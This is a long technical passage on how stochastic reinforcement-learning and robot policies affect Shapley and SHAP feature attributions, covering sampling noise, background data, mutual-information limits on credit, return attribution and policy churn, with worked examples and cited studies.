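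Averaging over many noise vectors doesn't necessarily help. If the policy is smooth enough, the average of the fixed-noise gradients equals the gradient of the mean action. Suppose a feature $s$ gives the distance by which the robot should swerve, and the action is $+s$ for half the noise vectors and $-s$ for the rest. The gradient with respect to $s$ is $+1$ on one route and $-1$ on the other, so the average is zero even though $s$ is the only feature that matters. It is better to group the noise vectors by route and report a separate attribution for each group.

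Log-probabilities are hard to obtain for these models because the density of an action depends on the whole refinement process. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses the denoising loss, which measures the network's error in predicting the noise in a partly refined action and is related to a lower bound on the log-probability. The paper traces a robot's behaviour to its training examples, so it takes gradients with respect to the network's weights. One could take the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input features, but this would explain the denoising loss and only approximate an explanation of the log-probability.

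Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, compute input attributions for a flow-matching policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The policy refines its actions over $T = 32$ steps. With $Z_t$ for the partly refined actions at step $t$ and $c$ for the encoded observations, their target is the sum of the squared outputs over all the steps:

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\lVert f_\theta(Z_t, c, t) \big\rVert^2.$$

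They treat each $Z_t$ as a constant when taking gradients, which cuts the link between steps. A single backward pass then covers all 32 steps. They weight the network's attention (how strongly its action part draws on each part of the input) by these gradients to get a relevance map.

This keeps the amount of computation small, but the quantity being explained is no longer the robot's action. An observation can affect the final action by changing an early step that later steps build on, and the cut removes that path from the gradient. Squaring the outputs removes the direction of movement. Because the gradient of a square is proportional to the output itself, outputs near zero also contribute very little, so the map might miss whatever causes the arm to hold still.

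The maps nevertheless picked out parts of the image that the policy needed. Agrawal and colleagues hid the top-ranked 10 per cent of image patches while the robot worked on 50 simulated tasks, using the same starting noise for every method they compared. The success rate was 18.8 per cent, compared with 65.8 per cent when random patches were hidden and 35.4 per cent when an attention-based method without gradients chose the patches. On a second benchmark, hiding 10 per cent of patches lowered success more when the attention-based method chose them, to 41.5 per cent compared with 59.5 per cent for Agrawal and colleagues' method. The attention-based method also changed the predicted actions slightly more in most single-step comparisons on both benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned their own method on separate runs of the same hiding test but used the published settings for the attention-based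 one, which may have favoured their method.

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the network's internal representation of the action as the target. They painted over the object a robot was supposed to handle and measured how far this representation shifted at each layer. In the policy they examined, the effect grew through the early and middle layers and faded in the late ones. This shows how far information about the object travels through the network, but not in which direction it changes the arm's movement.

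Newer designs may make the gradient problem easier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies*, train a policy that goes from noise to action in one step:

$$a = m(s, e) + \sigma(s, e)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $e$ is a noise vector that selects among different kinds of action, and $\varepsilon$ adds Gaussian noise around the one selected. They wanted a function that they could differentiate directly during training, and the same property would let an analyst compute $\partial a/\partial s_i$ for fixed noise without cutting any links. The formula also divides the randomness within a state into two parts:

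$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}_e\big(m(s,e)\big) + \mathbb{E}_e\big[\sigma^2(s,e)\big].$$

The first part measures how much the robot's different ways of acting differ from each other, and the second measures how imprecisely it carries out each one. An analyst could attribute each part to the input features separately, and so distinguish a feature that makes the robot's choice between left and right uncertain from one that makes its movements imprecise.

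## How random draws and weak dependence on the state blur the credit

Attributions for an action's probability can still be blurred. Sometimes the true credits are clear but the estimates are noisy, which more computation or a better way of reading the policy can fix. In other cases the action hardly depends on the state, so there is almost no credit to divide, and more computation won't help.

### Estimating a probability from drawn actions

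Take an agent that observes two features. Each set of features that it might know is a coalition, and two features make four coalitions. Suppose the probabilities of a right turn are as follows:

| What the agent can see | Probability of right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 |
| Both features | 0.6 |

Revealing feature 1 adds 0.1 in either order, and revealing feature 2 adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore 0.1 and 0.

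Now suppose the analyst's software treats the agent as a black box that returns an action instead of a probability. The software records $X = 1$ for a right turn and $X = 0$ for anything else. With one draw per coalition, its estimate for feature 1 is

$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(X_{1} - X_{\emptyset}) + (X_{12} - X_{2})\big].$$

A draw with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 or 0.25 here. The variance of the estimate is $\tfrac{1}{4}(0.24 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.25) = 0.245$, so its standard deviation is about 0.5, five times the credit itself. The estimate can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single set of draws never gives the true credit, and it gives the wrong sign 24 per cent of the time. The estimate for feature 2 is just as noisy and differs from zero 62 per cent of the time, even though the feature has no effect. Feature 2 gets more credit than feature 1 20 per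 cent of the time.

Averaging $m$ draws per coalition divides the variance by $m$. To reduce the standard deviation to 0.01, the analyst needs $0.245/0.01^2 = 2{,}450$ draws per coalition, or 9,800 in total, for one attribution in one state. Halving the error would take four times as many. If the software uses the probabilities from the network's output instead, it gets 0.1 and 0 with no sampling noise.

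Analysts who can't see the probabilities, for example because they only have access to a finished product, can still use fewer draws if they control the random numbers. Suppose the agent turns right whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of a right turn. If all four coalitions use the same number, feature 2 gets a credit of exactly 0 every time. Feature 1 gets a credit of 1 when the number lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise 0. The standard deviation per draw falls from about 0.5 to 0.3, so 900 shared random numbers are enough for an error of 0.01. The reduction in draws depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into actions, but the average credit doesn't, provided the sampler gets the probabilities right.

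With more features, the noise in each credit shrinks because the Shapley formula averages over more coalitions. For 16 features and probabilities near 0.5, one draw for each coalition gives each credit a standard deviation of about 0.065, but this takes 65,536 draws. About 93 per cent of a credit's variance comes from four coalitions: nothing known, only the feature in question known, everything except that feature known, and everything known. Across all 16 features there are 34 such coalitions, and an analyst with a limited number of draws should use most of them on those 34.

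Reading probabilities doesn't always remove all the noise, because the software still has to fill in hidden features from background data. Suppose it picks one background state at random, and the probability is 0.9 in half of these states and 0.1 in the other half. Reading the probability removes 0.09 of the variance but leaves 0.16, by the variance split in the previous section.

### Noise from the explanation method

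SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. KernelSHAP is the version that works with any model. It turns the calculation into a regression, in which each coalition $C$ is a data point and the credits are the coefficients:

$$v(C) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in C} \phi_i.$$

Each coalition has a weight of

$$w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)},$$

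where $n$ is the number of features. The fit has to be exact when the model knows no features and when it knows all of them. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values for that characteristic function.

When there are too many coalitions, KernelSHAP samples some of them and favours those with large weights, which contain very few features or almost all of them. With 16 features, the 32 coalitions that contain or lack exactly one feature carry about a third of the total weight. Two runs with different samples can give different credits even if every coalition value is exact. This noise comes from interactions between features. If each feature always adds the same amount, as in the two-feature example above, the regression fits perfectly and any large enough sample gives the right credits.

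The background rows are a second source of noise. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations vary across repeated runs on the same model and input. They studied classifiers for tabular data, not agents. These classifiers are deterministic and output a probability, so the results show how much noise SHAP itself can add to the explanation of a probability.

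In one example, a model denies a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. An applicant who wanted to know what to change would get different advice from each run.

The main experiments covered four datasets and five kinds of model. For each prediction, Hwang and colleagues ran the explainer five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They let KernelSHAP use up to 1,024 coalitions. That covers every coalition for the three datasets with 8 or 10 features, so the runs on those datasets disagree because of the background rows. German Credit has 16 features, so KernelSHAP could use under 2 per cent of the coalitions, and its results combine noise from the background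 rows with noise from sampling coalitions. With the same limit, the same would be true for an Atari agent with the 16 features that ReShap extracts.

With randomly chosen background rows for FT-Transformer, a neural network, at least one of the top three features changed in 28 per cent of pairs for German Credit, 30 per cent for a diabetes dataset, 24 per cent for an income dataset and 49 per cent for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on loan delinquency. The top feature itself differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs for Give Me Some Credit, but for German Credit and the diabetes data the usual top feature stayed first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

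The same runs look stable when measured by the straight-line distance between attributions. The share of pairs that exceeded Hwang and colleagues' threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model. They based that threshold on the distance between two random divisions of a total credit of 0.4, which gives about 0.125 for the ten features of Give Me Some Credit. With random background rows, the average distance from an attribution that used the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. When a prediction has little credit to divide, all its features could change rank without the distance coming near the threshold.

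Small errors can change a ranking when credits are close together. Suppose two features have true credits of 0.020 and 0.018, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. A single run puts them in the wrong order 24 per cent of the time, and two runs disagree about the order 36 per cent of the time. The estimates are close to the true credits in every run, but readers can't see this if a report lists only the names of the top features.

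Choosing background rows more carefully helped only partly. On Give Me Some Credit, selecting rows to represent the whole dataset lowered the share of pairs that disagreed about the top feature from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent. Replacing the data with cluster centres made repeated runs agree much more, but often on attributions that differed from the one based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the same dataset, 89 per cent had a different top three, compared with 6 per cent for random rows. Using cluster centres had changed the characteristic function, and so the quantity that SHAP was estimating.

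Credits for confident predictions weren't always more stable than those for uncertain ones. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they were less stable for several kinds of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that these credits were small and close together, so slight errors could reorder them. They recommend running the explainer several times and reporting the spread. This can be slow, since one run over the dataset's 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

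### How much credit there is to divide

By the efficiency axiom, the credits for action $a$ in state $s$ add up to

$$\sum_i \phi_i^a(s) = \pi(a \mid s) - \bar\pi(a), \qquad \bar\pi(a) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\pi(a \mid S)\big],$$

where $\bar\pi(a)$ is the agent's average probability of taking $a$ over the states it visits. If the probability in this state is close to that average, the features have little to share. How large the total typically is depends on how closely the agent's actions are tied to its state. Mutual information, written $I(S;A)$, measures this link. It is zero when knowing the state wouldn't help anyone predict the action.

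A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, it limits the difference in the probability they give to any event to $\sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. Here $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with natural logarithms. With the policy in state $s$ as $P$ and the agent's average behaviour as $Q$, this gives

$$\Big|\sum_i \phi_i^a(s)\Big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)}.$$

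The mutual information is the average of this divergence over the visited states:

$$I(S;A) = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)\Big].$$

Because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big|\sum_i \phi_i^a(S)\Big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;A)}{2}}.$$

The two-feature example nearly reaches this limit. Suppose feature 1 has two equally common values, which give right turns a probability of 0.6 and 0.4. The mutual information is 0.0201, so the average size of the total credit can't exceed 0.1003, and it is actually 0.1. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the credit would be 0.05 and the mutual information 0.005. An analyst who had to estimate the credit by drawing actions would then need about four times as many draws for the same relative precision. A weak link between state and action therefore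 also makes sampling noise larger relative to the credit.

A small total could in principle conceal large credits with opposite signs. The characteristic function in SVERL limits this, because it averages the policy over visited states that share the known features. Revealing another feature makes this average more specific, and the mean square of the change can't exceed the variance of $\pi(a \mid S)$ over all visited states. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes, so

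$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\phi_i^a(S)^2\big] \le \mathrm{Var}\big(\pi(a \mid S)\big) \le \frac{I(S;A)}{2}.$$

Large individual credits can still occur in rare states, but they can't be typical when the mutual information is small.

KernelSHAP doesn't have this protection, because it normally fills in hidden features with values that may not fit the known ones. Suppose two warning lights always go on and off together, and an agent turns right with probability 0.5 whether they are on or off. Its actions carry no information about the lights. However, the network would output 1 if only the first light were on and 0 if only the second were on, although neither ever happens. When both lights are on, KernelSHAP includes the outputs for these impossible combinations and gives the first light a credit of 0.25 and the second −0.25. The credits still add up to zero, but individually they describe behaviour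 that the agent never shows.

### Why entropy is the wrong measure

It might seem that more random agents should have smaller credits, so that policy entropy would show how much there is to explain. But mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

$$I(S;A) = \mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) - \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid S))\big].$$

The last term is the agent's average policy entropy, and the equally important first term is the entropy of its overall mix of actions.

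Suppose the driverless vehicle can only turn right or left, and half of all signs point right and half point left. The table compares five possible policies. The total credit is the absolute value of the sum of the credits for a right turn. This value is the same at both kinds of sign.

| Policy | Probability of right at a right sign | Probability of right at a left sign | Average entropy | Mutual information | Total credit | Upper limit |
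|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a direction at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually turns right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually follows the sign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Always follows the sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The vehicle that picks a direction at random has the highest possible entropy, and the one that always turns right has the lowest. The sign gets no credit in either case, because neither vehicle reacts to it. The two policies with an entropy of 0.33 are equally random at every junction, but the sign's credit is 0 in one and 0.4 in the other.

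Entropy is informative about the credits only near its maximum. With $A$ actions, the mutual information can't exceed $\log A$ minus the average entropy, so an agent that is almost uniformly random in every state must have small credits. The Pong agents that Jang and colleagues trained had a moderate average entropy, 1.13 out of a possible 1.79, so their mutual information could be anything from 0 to 0.66. That allows an average total credit of up to 0.57 for a single action.

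The same reasoning applies to other targets, such as the expected return. Beechey and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses in the first version of their framework. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero for every board. Every feature therefore gets zero credit, even though the agent has to look at the board to choose its moves.

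### Small credits in trained agents

The clearest published case of vanishing credits in trained agents comes from agents that always took the same action. In the ReShap experiments, Qian and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-networks (DQN) and two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes per environment. In the maze game MsPacman, the A2C agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and its SHAP values were negligible. The same happened in the game RoadRunner, where another A2C agent took action 4 in all 278,159 states.

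ReShap simplified the MsPacman agent into a decision tree with a single leaf, which always chose action 8, and a linear formula, which was the constant 8. Both agreed perfectly with the agent, but Qian and colleagues point out that this agreement is uninformative.

These particular policies were the cause, not A2C in general. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, the A2C agent used several actions, and vertical velocity was the most influential feature, as it was for DQN and PPO. The DQN and PPO agents also varied their actions in both Atari games.

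Earlier work on SILVER, the method that ReShap extends, is consistent with this. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) used Shapley values to turn trained policies into simple linear rules. Their method groups states by their attributions and then looks for the boundary between the groups, so it needs credits that differ between actions. They tested DQN, PPO and A2C on two standard control problems, CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The rules derived from all three algorithms earned the maximum reward of 500 on this task. CartPole almost guarantees some credit, because always pushing the same way can't keep the pole balanced. If the pushes are coded as 0 and 1 and are equally common, the credits for a deterministic policy's action sum to 0.5 or −0.5 in every state.

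*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended the method to MsPacman and RoadRunner before ReShap. In its listed sample of MsPacman states, the A2C agent took three different actions. Some credits in that sample were above 3, and feature 11 was the most influential overall.

Credits of that size could describe the number of the action, which runs from 0 to 8 in this game, but not a probability, because revealing a feature can't change a probability by more than 1. One of the DQN agent's credits was 362.5, which is too large even for an action number, so it must describe some other output, perhaps the network's value estimates. The sizes of the credits therefore can't be compared across algorithms, and a larger credit doesn't show that an agent depends more on its state.

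The meaning of ReShap's negligible values also depends on whether SHAP explained the chosen action or its probability. Qian and colleagues recorded the A2C agent's behaviour with action sampling switched off, so action 8 was the agent's top choice in every state. If SHAP explained the chosen action, the credits had to be zero. The probability of action 8 could still have varied between, say, 0.3 and 0.9, in which case the state would have influenced an agent that sampled its actions. If SHAP explained the probability, the negligible values suggest that the probability barely changed.

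An analyst can tell these cases apart without computing any Shapley values. Running the network once on each visited state gives $\pi(a \mid s)$, averaging over those states gives $\bar\pi(a)$, and the mutual information can be computed from the two. If the mutual information is close to zero, the policy ignores the state. If it is well above zero but the top action never changes, features deserve credit for changing the action probabilities, which an explanation of the top action would miss.

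## How random behaviour changes the states behind an explanation

Shapley attributions depend on the states used to fill in hidden features, and those states usually come from the agent's past behaviour. More random behaviour in one part of the environment can therefore change the attributions for states in another part.

### Two ways to fill in a hidden feature

Suppose the driverless vehicle is at the first junction and the distance on the sign is hidden. As before, SVERL averages the policy over the visited states that match the known features, here those in which the arrow points right:

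$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

Here $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the conditional steady-state distribution, the share of those visits that go to state $s'$.

The alternative is to fill in features independently. This keeps the known features and takes the hidden ones, $\bar C$, from any visited state, whether or not the combination makes sense:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar C}).$$

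KernelSHAP normally works this way.

Beechey and colleagues work through the conditional version for a route with two junctions. The signs read "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", the vehicle obeys both, and each junction accounts for half of its visits. With nothing known, the probability of a right turn is 0.5. Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so at the first junction the probability rises to 1 as soon as one of them is known. Direction and distance therefore each get

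$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25.$$

Any network that makes these two turns gets the same credits, even if it ignores the distance. Independent fill-in can distinguish such networks because it also runs them on two signs that don't exist on the route, "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles". As in the earlier comparison of Agents A and B, a network that only follows the arrow then gets 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, while one that responds to either feature gets 0.25 for each.

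So conditional fill-in can give half of the credit to a feature that the network never uses. Beechey and colleagues accept this because the credit measures what a feature reveals about the agent's action. They add that trained networks rarely ignore an input completely. They object to independent fill-in because the network's output for an impossible state has no clear meaning. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for control tasks. Filling in a robot's features independently can break physical constraints, while the conditional distributions are hard to model and take a lot of computation to estimate.

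Which error matters more depends on what the vehicle will encounter. If it will only drive this route, the two networks will always behave identically. If it might encounter new signs, the difference between the networks could cause an accident, and conditional fill-in can't reveal that difference.

Conditional fill-in also runs into trouble with continuous features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple estimate that picks stored states whose known features match exactly. If the features are precise measurements, such as speeds and angles, no other stored state may match even one of them. Knowing any single feature then identifies the current state, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit. Each of the $n$ features is first equally often, and each gets

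$$\phi_i = \frac{\pi(a \mid s) - \bar\pi(a)}{n},$$

where $\bar\pi(a)$ is the agent's average probability of taking $a$. The credits are equal whatever the network does with its inputs.

An analyst therefore needs a method that also learns from similar states. One option is to train a network to predict the average from the known features. Li, Shan and colleagues instead use kernels, which measure how similar two states are. Computing their conditional estimate exactly takes a number of operations that grows as $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of stored states. An approximation with $q$ components reduces this to roughly $q^2n + q^3$. For 10,000 states and 100 components, that is about 10,000 times fewer operations.

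### How behaviour elsewhere changes the credit here

On Beechey and colleagues' map, every trip passes both junctions, so the visits are split equally. Now suppose that three passengers in four get out between the junctions, which ends the trip. For every four visits to the first junction there is now one visit to the second, so the first takes 80 per cent of the visits. With nothing known, the probability of a right turn is now 0.8, and each feature gets

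$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.1.$$

The vehicle is still certain to turn right at the first junction, and the network's weights have not changed. The credits have fallen by 60 per cent because a right turn is now closer to what the vehicle usually does. In general, if the first junction accounts for a share $p$ of the visits, each feature's credit is $(1-p)/2$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1.

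Independent fill-in has the same problem. For the network that only follows the arrow, the credit for direction falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

At the second junction, each feature's credit for the left turn rises from 0.25 to 0.4 because a left turn has become unusual. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's credits for an action always average to zero when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. Here the credits for a right turn are 0.1 at the first junction and −0.4 at the second, so their weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0$. An analyst who averages signed credits over an agent's whole experience will therefore get zero for every feature, and should average the credits' absolute values instead.

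A change in the policy itself can have a similar effect. Suppose all passengers stay on board again, but the vehicle starts to turn at random at the second junction, and a wrong turn leads around the block and back to the same sign. The vehicle now visits the second junction twice per trip on average, so the first junction's share of visits falls to one third. This change in visits alone would lower the baseline from 0.5 to 0.33, but the vehicle now also turns right half the time at the second junction, which raises the baseline to 0.67. Each feature's credit at the first junction therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.17, although the vehicle behaves the same way there as before.

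Random behaviour can also make an explanation more informative. Suppose instead that a wrong turn at the second junction leads to a ring road, where the sign reads "left, 10 miles" and the vehicle obeys it. The three junctions now take 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the visits. A distance of 10 miles no longer identifies the first junction, since it also appears on the ring road, where the vehicle turns left. The values at the first junction are as follows:

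| Known features | Probability of right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Distance only | 0.67 |
| Direction only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Direction now gets a credit of 0.37 and distance gets 0.03. Conditional fill-in can separate the two features because the vehicle got lost and visited a state in which they point to different actions. A more predictable vehicle would never have visited such a state.

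These examples are derivations, but they matter in practice when comparing two versions of an agent. Using the same background states for both removes the effect of differences in how often they visit each state, though not the effect of what the new policy does in those states. In the example with the loop around the block, keeping the original half-and-half mix of states would give a baseline of 0.75 and credits of 0.125. Reporting the baseline next to the credits helps readers see which of the two has changed.

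### Explaining the return

The attributions so far explain what the agent does. SVERL's outcome game explains what the agent achieves, by dividing up its expected return. Its characteristic function is

$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{s,C}}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big].$$

The policy $\pi_{s,C}$ is the same as the agent's own policy except in state $s$, where it uses the average action probabilities for an agent that knows only the features in $C$. Any loss of return therefore comes from missing information in state $s$.

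At the first junction in Beechey and colleagues' example, the sign affects which way the vehicle goes, but both features get zero credit for the return because the left and right routes are equally long. At the second junction, a left turn leads to a return of 9, and a right turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip with −1. With neither feature known, the vehicle turns each way half the time, so its expected return is 4. Either feature is enough to restore the full 9, so each gets 2.5. If 80 per cent of visits were to the first junction, the vehicle would turn left only 20 per cent of the time with neither feature known. Its expected return would then be 1, and each feature would get 4.

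The outcome game can also give credit to features that get none under a simpler target. For example, the predicted return of the perfect noughts-and-crosses player gave every feature zero credit. But when the opponent threatens to win, the outcome game gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

Another of Beechey and colleagues' examples shows how strongly the frequency of visits to each state can affect these credits. An agent walks through four squares to a goal. Square 1 is west of square 2, and squares 2, 3 and 4 lead north to the goal. The agent goes east from square 1 and north from the others. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching the goal adds 10. The two features are the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. Half of the episodes start in square 1 and half in square 2, so square 1 receives one seventh of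 the visits and each of the others receives two sevenths.

In square 1, a move north costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is. If it goes east with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$6 - \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With nothing known, $p$ is 1/7 and the return is 0. Knowing $y$ leaves squares 1 and 2 as candidates, which raises $p$ to 1/3 and the return to 4. Knowing $x$ identifies the square and gives the full return of 6. The credits are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$.

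If a fraction $q$ of episodes starts in square 1, the same calculation gives credits of $2/q$ and $1/q$. These are 2 and 1 when every episode starts there, and 20 and 10 when one in ten does, although the agent's policy is unchanged and its return from square 1 is still 6. The agent with hidden features does what usually works elsewhere, so it keeps walking north into the wall. A stochastic policy that reaches some state only through an unlikely draw can produce similarly large credits there. Discounting limits their size because later negative rewards count for less.

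### Why returns cost more to estimate

An analyst can get an action's probability from one pass through the policy network, but has to run episodes or train another network to predict the expected return. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, a single episode gives the exact return. With random actions, the return varies between episodes, so the analyst has to average across them.

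Hiding features can make even a deterministic agent behave randomly. At the second junction, a vehicle with every feature hidden gets a return of 9 or −1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 5. Estimating its expected return with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2,500 trips, while one trip is enough when the vehicle can see the whole sign.

A stochastic policy also makes random choices in all the later states. Suppose each step adds an independent random amount to the reward, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the discounted return is then

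$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{2k} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Its standard deviation is about 2.3 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. Reaching the same precision therefore takes nearly ten times as many episodes at 0.99, even though the policy is equally random at each step.

The analyst needs a separate expected return for each combination of state and set of known features. The smallest version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* has 53 states and 8 features, so it requires 13,568 expected returns. At 2,500 episodes each, that would take about 34 million episodes.

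The paper avoids this by training a single network to predict all of these returns, with the state being explained and the set of known features as extra inputs. In this small game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Reusing the original agent's experience was faster than running new episodes, but it works only if that experience covers the states that an agent with hidden features would reach. In a version with over 100,000 states, exact credits could still be computed for action probabilities but not for the return, so the return estimates could not be checked against exact values. The experiments used DQN agents and did not measure how much computation random actions add.

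### Background data in trained agents

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured how attributions depend on background data in six simulated control tasks: a moon landing and five tasks in which a robot had to move forward as fast as possible. They trained the agents with TD3 and TQC, two algorithms they chose for high returns with little fluctuation. TD3 learns a deterministic policy, while TQC learns a stochastic one that developers usually run on its mean action after training. The results therefore show how background data affects attributions for fairly repeatable agents, and nobody appears to have published a replication with more random ones.

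For each task, they recorded ten episodes and drew between 1 and 1,000 background states from those episodes. They used KernelSHAP with independent fill-in to explain the agent's actions in 1,000 other states, then compared each set of attributions with the one based on 1,000 background states. They also tried using cluster centres (averages of groups of similar states) as background states instead of randomly sampled ones.

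The error fell roughly as $N^{-k}$, where $N$ is the number of background states. When $k$ is 0.5, quadrupling $N$ roughly halves the error. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Task | Features | $k$, sampled states | $k$, cluster centres | Correlation of importance with return after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 | −0.829 |
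| Swimmer | 8 | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.909 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.51 | 0.71 | −0.036 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.47 | 0.64 | −0.687 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.49 | 0.57 | −0.530 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.557 |

The errors were small even with little data. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the fitted curves give an error of about 5 per cent of the action's standard deviation for 100 sampled states and 1.4 per cent for 100 cluster centres. Engelhardt and colleagues recommend clustering, which took seconds, while computing the attributions took up to several hours. For tabular classifiers, however, Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres often changed which features ranked highest. A cluster centre may be a state that never occurs, so it can mislead when the model's output changes abruptly between neighbouring states.

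This experiment measured how quickly the attributions settle for one collection of states. It couldn't show whether those were the right states, because the reference came from the same ten episodes. For the vehicle that spends 80 per cent of its visits at the first junction, adding background states would bring the estimate closer to 0.1 rather than 0.25.

Ten episodes may also be too few for an agent that acts at random. If the agent takes a detour in one episode out of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten episodes will not include it, however many states the analyst draws from them. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per environment for ReShap, which makes missing such a detour very unlikely.

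### When important features don't affect the return

Engelhardt and colleagues also tested whether the features that matter most for an agent's actions matter most for its return. They defined a feature's importance as the average size of its SHAP values, scaled so that different actions were comparable. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If importance predicts the loss of return, the correlation between importance and the remaining return should be strongly negative. It was −0.909 in Swimmer, a snake-like robot, but −0.036 in Hopper.

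In Hopper, hiding any feature caused almost the same drastic loss of return, whether the feature's importance was high or low. This loss came largely from the trained policy rather than the task. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents without one of the features, most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent.

In several tasks, features with low importance turned out to be crucial because, without them, the robot fell over or the episode ended when a reading left its permitted range. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the mismatch is more common in unstable tasks like these, and that interactions between features may contribute. The choice of states may also explain it. The SHAP values describe actions in states that the intact agent visits, where the robot is mostly upright. A feature that changes those actions only slightly can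 still determine whether the robot stays upright, and after a fall, the robot is in states that the background data may not contain. The outcome game would include the effect of the fall, but Engelhardt and colleagues left attributions for the return to future work because of the computation required.

Swimmer has a different problem, which the high correlation doesn't reflect. When the agent couldn't observe the angle of the robot's front tip, the distribution of its returns had two peaks. The agent still observed how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of a swing, so it doesn't show which side the tip is on. In some episodes the agent's movements happened to suit the side the tip was on and it did well, while in others the robot stopped moving completely.

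When the robot gets stuck in some episodes but not others, the average return describes neither kind of episode and is harder to estimate. With all its features, the Swimmer agent had a mean return of 353.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If half the episodes without the tip angle returned 350 and the rest returned 0, the standard deviation would be 175. An analyst would then need about 5,000 times as many episodes to estimate the average with the same precision, and would learn more from reporting how often the robot gets stuck.

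## Explaining a policy that keeps changing

Each attribution so far describes one fixed set of network weights. Training changes the weights with every update, and an agent that keeps learning after deployment never reaches a final set. An attribution for such an agent can be exact when an analyst computes it and wrong a few updates later. How soon it goes out of date depends on how much each update changes the policy and on how the attribution was computed.

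### How much one update changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a deep Q-learning agent needs about one update before its preferred action changes in 10 per cent of all states. They also asked more than 50 practitioners to estimate this number, and the median answer was 1,000.

They defined the change in a state as the share of probability that moves from some actions to others:

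$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\big|.$$

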